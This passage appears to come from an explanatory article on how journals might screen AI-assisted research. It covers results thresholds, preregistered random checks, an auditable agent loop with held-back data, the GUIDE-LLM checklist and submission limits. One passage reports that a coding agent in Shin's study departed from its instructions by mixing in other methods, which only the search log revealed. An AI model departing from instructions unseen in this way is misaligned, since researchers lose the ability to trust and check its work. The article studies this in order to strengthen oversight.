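With 200 tries, nearly every hypothesis qualifies, so the editor learns almost nothing from the five checks. The share of accepted papers that are false is then close to 75%, the same as if the journal accepted papers at random.

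The journal can restore the value of the checks by asking for more. If researchers try 100 analyses and the journal asks for 20 favourable results, a false hypothesis will qualify about once in ten million attempts, while a true one nearly always will. The journal has to keep raising the number as analyses become easier to run. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog summary of the working paper, dyb writes that Fishman and Sekeres also prove that asking for more results works better than demanding smaller p-values.

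They compared an agent that reproduced a paper in 14 minutes with the fastest human team in an earlier project, which took 40 hours, and estimated that checking is now about 172 times faster. The median economics paper in their sample reported 50 regressions. By their estimate, a journal would now have to ask for about 7,000 to keep the share of false findings at 5%. They offer this figure to show that counting checks no longer makes sense, and it depends on that single comparison.

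Achim seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that demanding more from authors becomes a more burdensome and less effective filter as research gets easier to produce. But the editor in Achim's model asks for more ambitious papers, which weak researchers can imitate with AI, whereas Fishman and Sekeres's editor asks for results that are harder to obtain when the hypothesis is false, however fast the agent works.

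Instead of longer lists, Fishman and Sekeres propose that researchers commit to every reasonable analysis before seeing any results. One agent would list the analyses, a second would check the list, and a program would run every analysis and keep a record that nobody can alter. In Sekeres's version, an editor picks a few analyses at random from the list after the paper arrives. In the example above, one favourable result from a random pick raises the chance that the hypothesis is true from 25% to 77%, and two raise it to 97%. These figures do not depend on how many analyses the researcher had already tried.

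Both proposals depend on conditions that journals may struggle to meet. The journal has to commit to its rule in advance and apply it even to an exciting paper. Someone also has to set the hypothesis and the list of reasonable analyses before the researcher knows the results, because an author who writes the list after searching can leave out the analyses that fail.

The list must also be finite and include the choices a sceptic would question, but not analyses that test a different claim. Sekeres's calculation assumes that the analyses are independent, which he acknowledges is a weakness. Real analyses share the same participants, so if one group is happier by chance, most of the analyses will show it. The 97% figure would then greatly overstate how convincing two random picks are.

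Even a perfect list of requirements for one hypothesis does not stop a researcher from trying many hypotheses. If a false hypothesis has a 1% chance of passing every requirement, an agent that tries 100 false hypotheses has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Sekeres says nobody has yet worked out what journals should do when authors choose their hypotheses with the journal's rule in mind.

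### Logging the search and holding back data

Another approach lets the agent search freely but records everything it tries and tests the final script on data it has never used. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Shin (2026) sets up the search with four files. One contains the instructions, and another holds the analysis script, the only file the agent may edit. A third scores each version of the script on the same data, and the fourth logs every attempt, including failures. When the search ends, the researcher scores the final script once on the held-back data.

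Shin tried this on a forecasting problem, combining 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. Claude Code ran three separate searches on data up to 2016, with 661 experiments in all. Shin then added the data for 2017 to 2025. The table compares the size of the forecast errors with those from a simple average of the forecasters:

| Search | Experiments | Errors on the search data | Errors on the later data |
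|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 14.2% lower | 5.5% lower |
| 2 | 228 | 49.0% lower | 18.9% lower |
| 3 | 201 | 19.2% lower | 8.9% higher |

All three searches looked successful on the data the agent had used. On later data, the third search's improvement vanished and the other two improvements shrank by more than half. Neither remaining improvement is statistically significant, since the later data cover only 36 quarters.

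The log also showed that all three searches ended up mixing in other methods, although Shin had told the agent to improve one particular method without combining it with others. Shin had also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. A reader who saw only the final script would not know that the agent had departed from its instructions, but a journal that required the log could ask about it.

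The great advantage for behavioural science is that a researcher who tests one chosen analysis once on held-back participants has a 5% chance of a false positive, whether the agent tried two analyses or 2,000. The drawback is lower power. If a researcher with 780 participants holds back half of them for the final test, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 falls from about 80% to about 50%. The correction described earlier, which replays an agent on subsamples, lost about as much power.

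The method also relies on nobody looking at the held-back data early. Shin could guarantee this by adding the later figures only after the searches had ended, but a psychologist who already has the full dataset cannot prove that they didn't look. A survey company or data archive could withhold part of the sample until the researcher submits a final script. Shin calls the held-back data a guardrail, not proof, and adds that a model's training data may include information about the later period. This is less of a problem for a new experiment, whose results are not in any model's training data.

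### Disclosure rules and the LLM checklist

Disclosure rules could reveal flaws that data and code do not show, such as trying many labelling prompts and reporting only one, but most current rules concern writing. *Psychological Research* follows the policy of its publisher, Springer Nature, and does not ask authors to declare AI copy-editing. Strobach and Pazhoohi plan to require authors to document any other use and provide representative examples, such as prompts. But authors will choose the examples, so someone who tried fifty prompts can present only the one that worked.

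The most detailed standard is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for studies in which an LLM is part of the research design. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, developed it by having experts vote on possible items. There were 68 experts in the first round and 80 in the second, and each item needed more than two thirds of the votes to stay in. The final version has 14 items. Researchers must report:

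- what they used the LLM for, and how much of the work was automated
- the exact version of the model, its settings and how they accessed it
- the exact prompts
- how people validated the output, and any later processing
- whether they shared their code, how they handled personal data, and any ties to AI companies

These details help other researchers repeat a study, because "ChatGPT" can refer to many models. The validation item also addresses a serious weakness, since more than half of the papers that recommended LLMs for labelling ignored validation. But the checklist does not include the number of prompts or models the researchers tried. A comparison with other models, which could reveal that a finding depends on one of them, did not get enough votes and is optional. The reasons for choosing the model and the prompt are also optional.

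The checklist is also less useful for coding agents. Feuerriegel and colleagues accept that reporting every prompt may be impractical for an agent, and ask for documentation that is as full as is feasible. A log like Shin's would provide much more detail. Some researchers already use GUIDE-LLM. For example, *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a completed checklist that describes the LLMs' roles as conversation partners and coaches for the participants. No one has yet tested whether papers with the checklist contain fewer flaws.

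Disclosure also depends on authors being honest, and the evidence on that is discouraging. He and Bu (2025) examined about 75,000 papers published since 2023 across many fields and found that only 76 disclosed using AI. Many of the others may not have used it, but far more than 76 must have. Some authors probably don't know what they need to disclose. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* criticises the policies of three major psychology publishers for relying on oversimplified claims about what LLMs do.

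*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) points out that detectors estimate whether an AI system wrote a text, while an editor needs to know whether the author broke the journal's rules. An author who wrote a draft and had an LLM polish it may get the same score as one who had an LLM write everything. Before rejecting papers because of a detector's score, a journal would need to know how often the detector flags authors who followed the rules.

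### Limits and fees on submissions

Submission limits and fees give reviewers more time for each paper and may persuade authors to hold back their weaker work, but they do not expose flaws. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several that began in 2026. The preprint server arXiv now accepts at most two submissions a month from each person, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. From January 2027, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow each author three submissions a year. *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September because its earlier limit had not been enough.

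Lawford's model explains why a limit on submissions might improve their quality as well as reduce their number. Suppose an author may submit only two manuscripts, and each manuscript is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. If the author has written four, the best two will have an average value of 0.70. If AI helps the same author write 20 of similar quality, the best two will average 0.93.

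Authors therefore need to know which of their papers are best. Evidence from machine learning conferences suggests that they do, although they greatly overestimate their chances of acceptance. At one conference, the median author expected a 70% chance when the acceptance rate was about 25%. At another, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

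But an author who has let an agent search for findings may well rank the most striking false positive first and the careful null result last, in which case a limit would remove the null result. Behavioural journals could avoid this by exempting Registered Reports and replications from the limit.

Unlike a submission limit, a fee lets an author with many strong papers submit them all. In Lawford's model, a fee does better than a limit if it deters all authors equally. It does worse if some find it much harder to pay, since well-funded authors keep submitting weak papers while others stop submitting good ones. As the number of manuscripts grows, the fee has to rise to hold submissions down, and it may eventually exclude some authors altogether.

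Neither measure helps much if authors submit their papers elsewhere. Fourie concludes that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if some authors try fewer journals before giving up. The same is true of a limit at a single journal, which may send the surplus papers to smaller journals with fewer editors.
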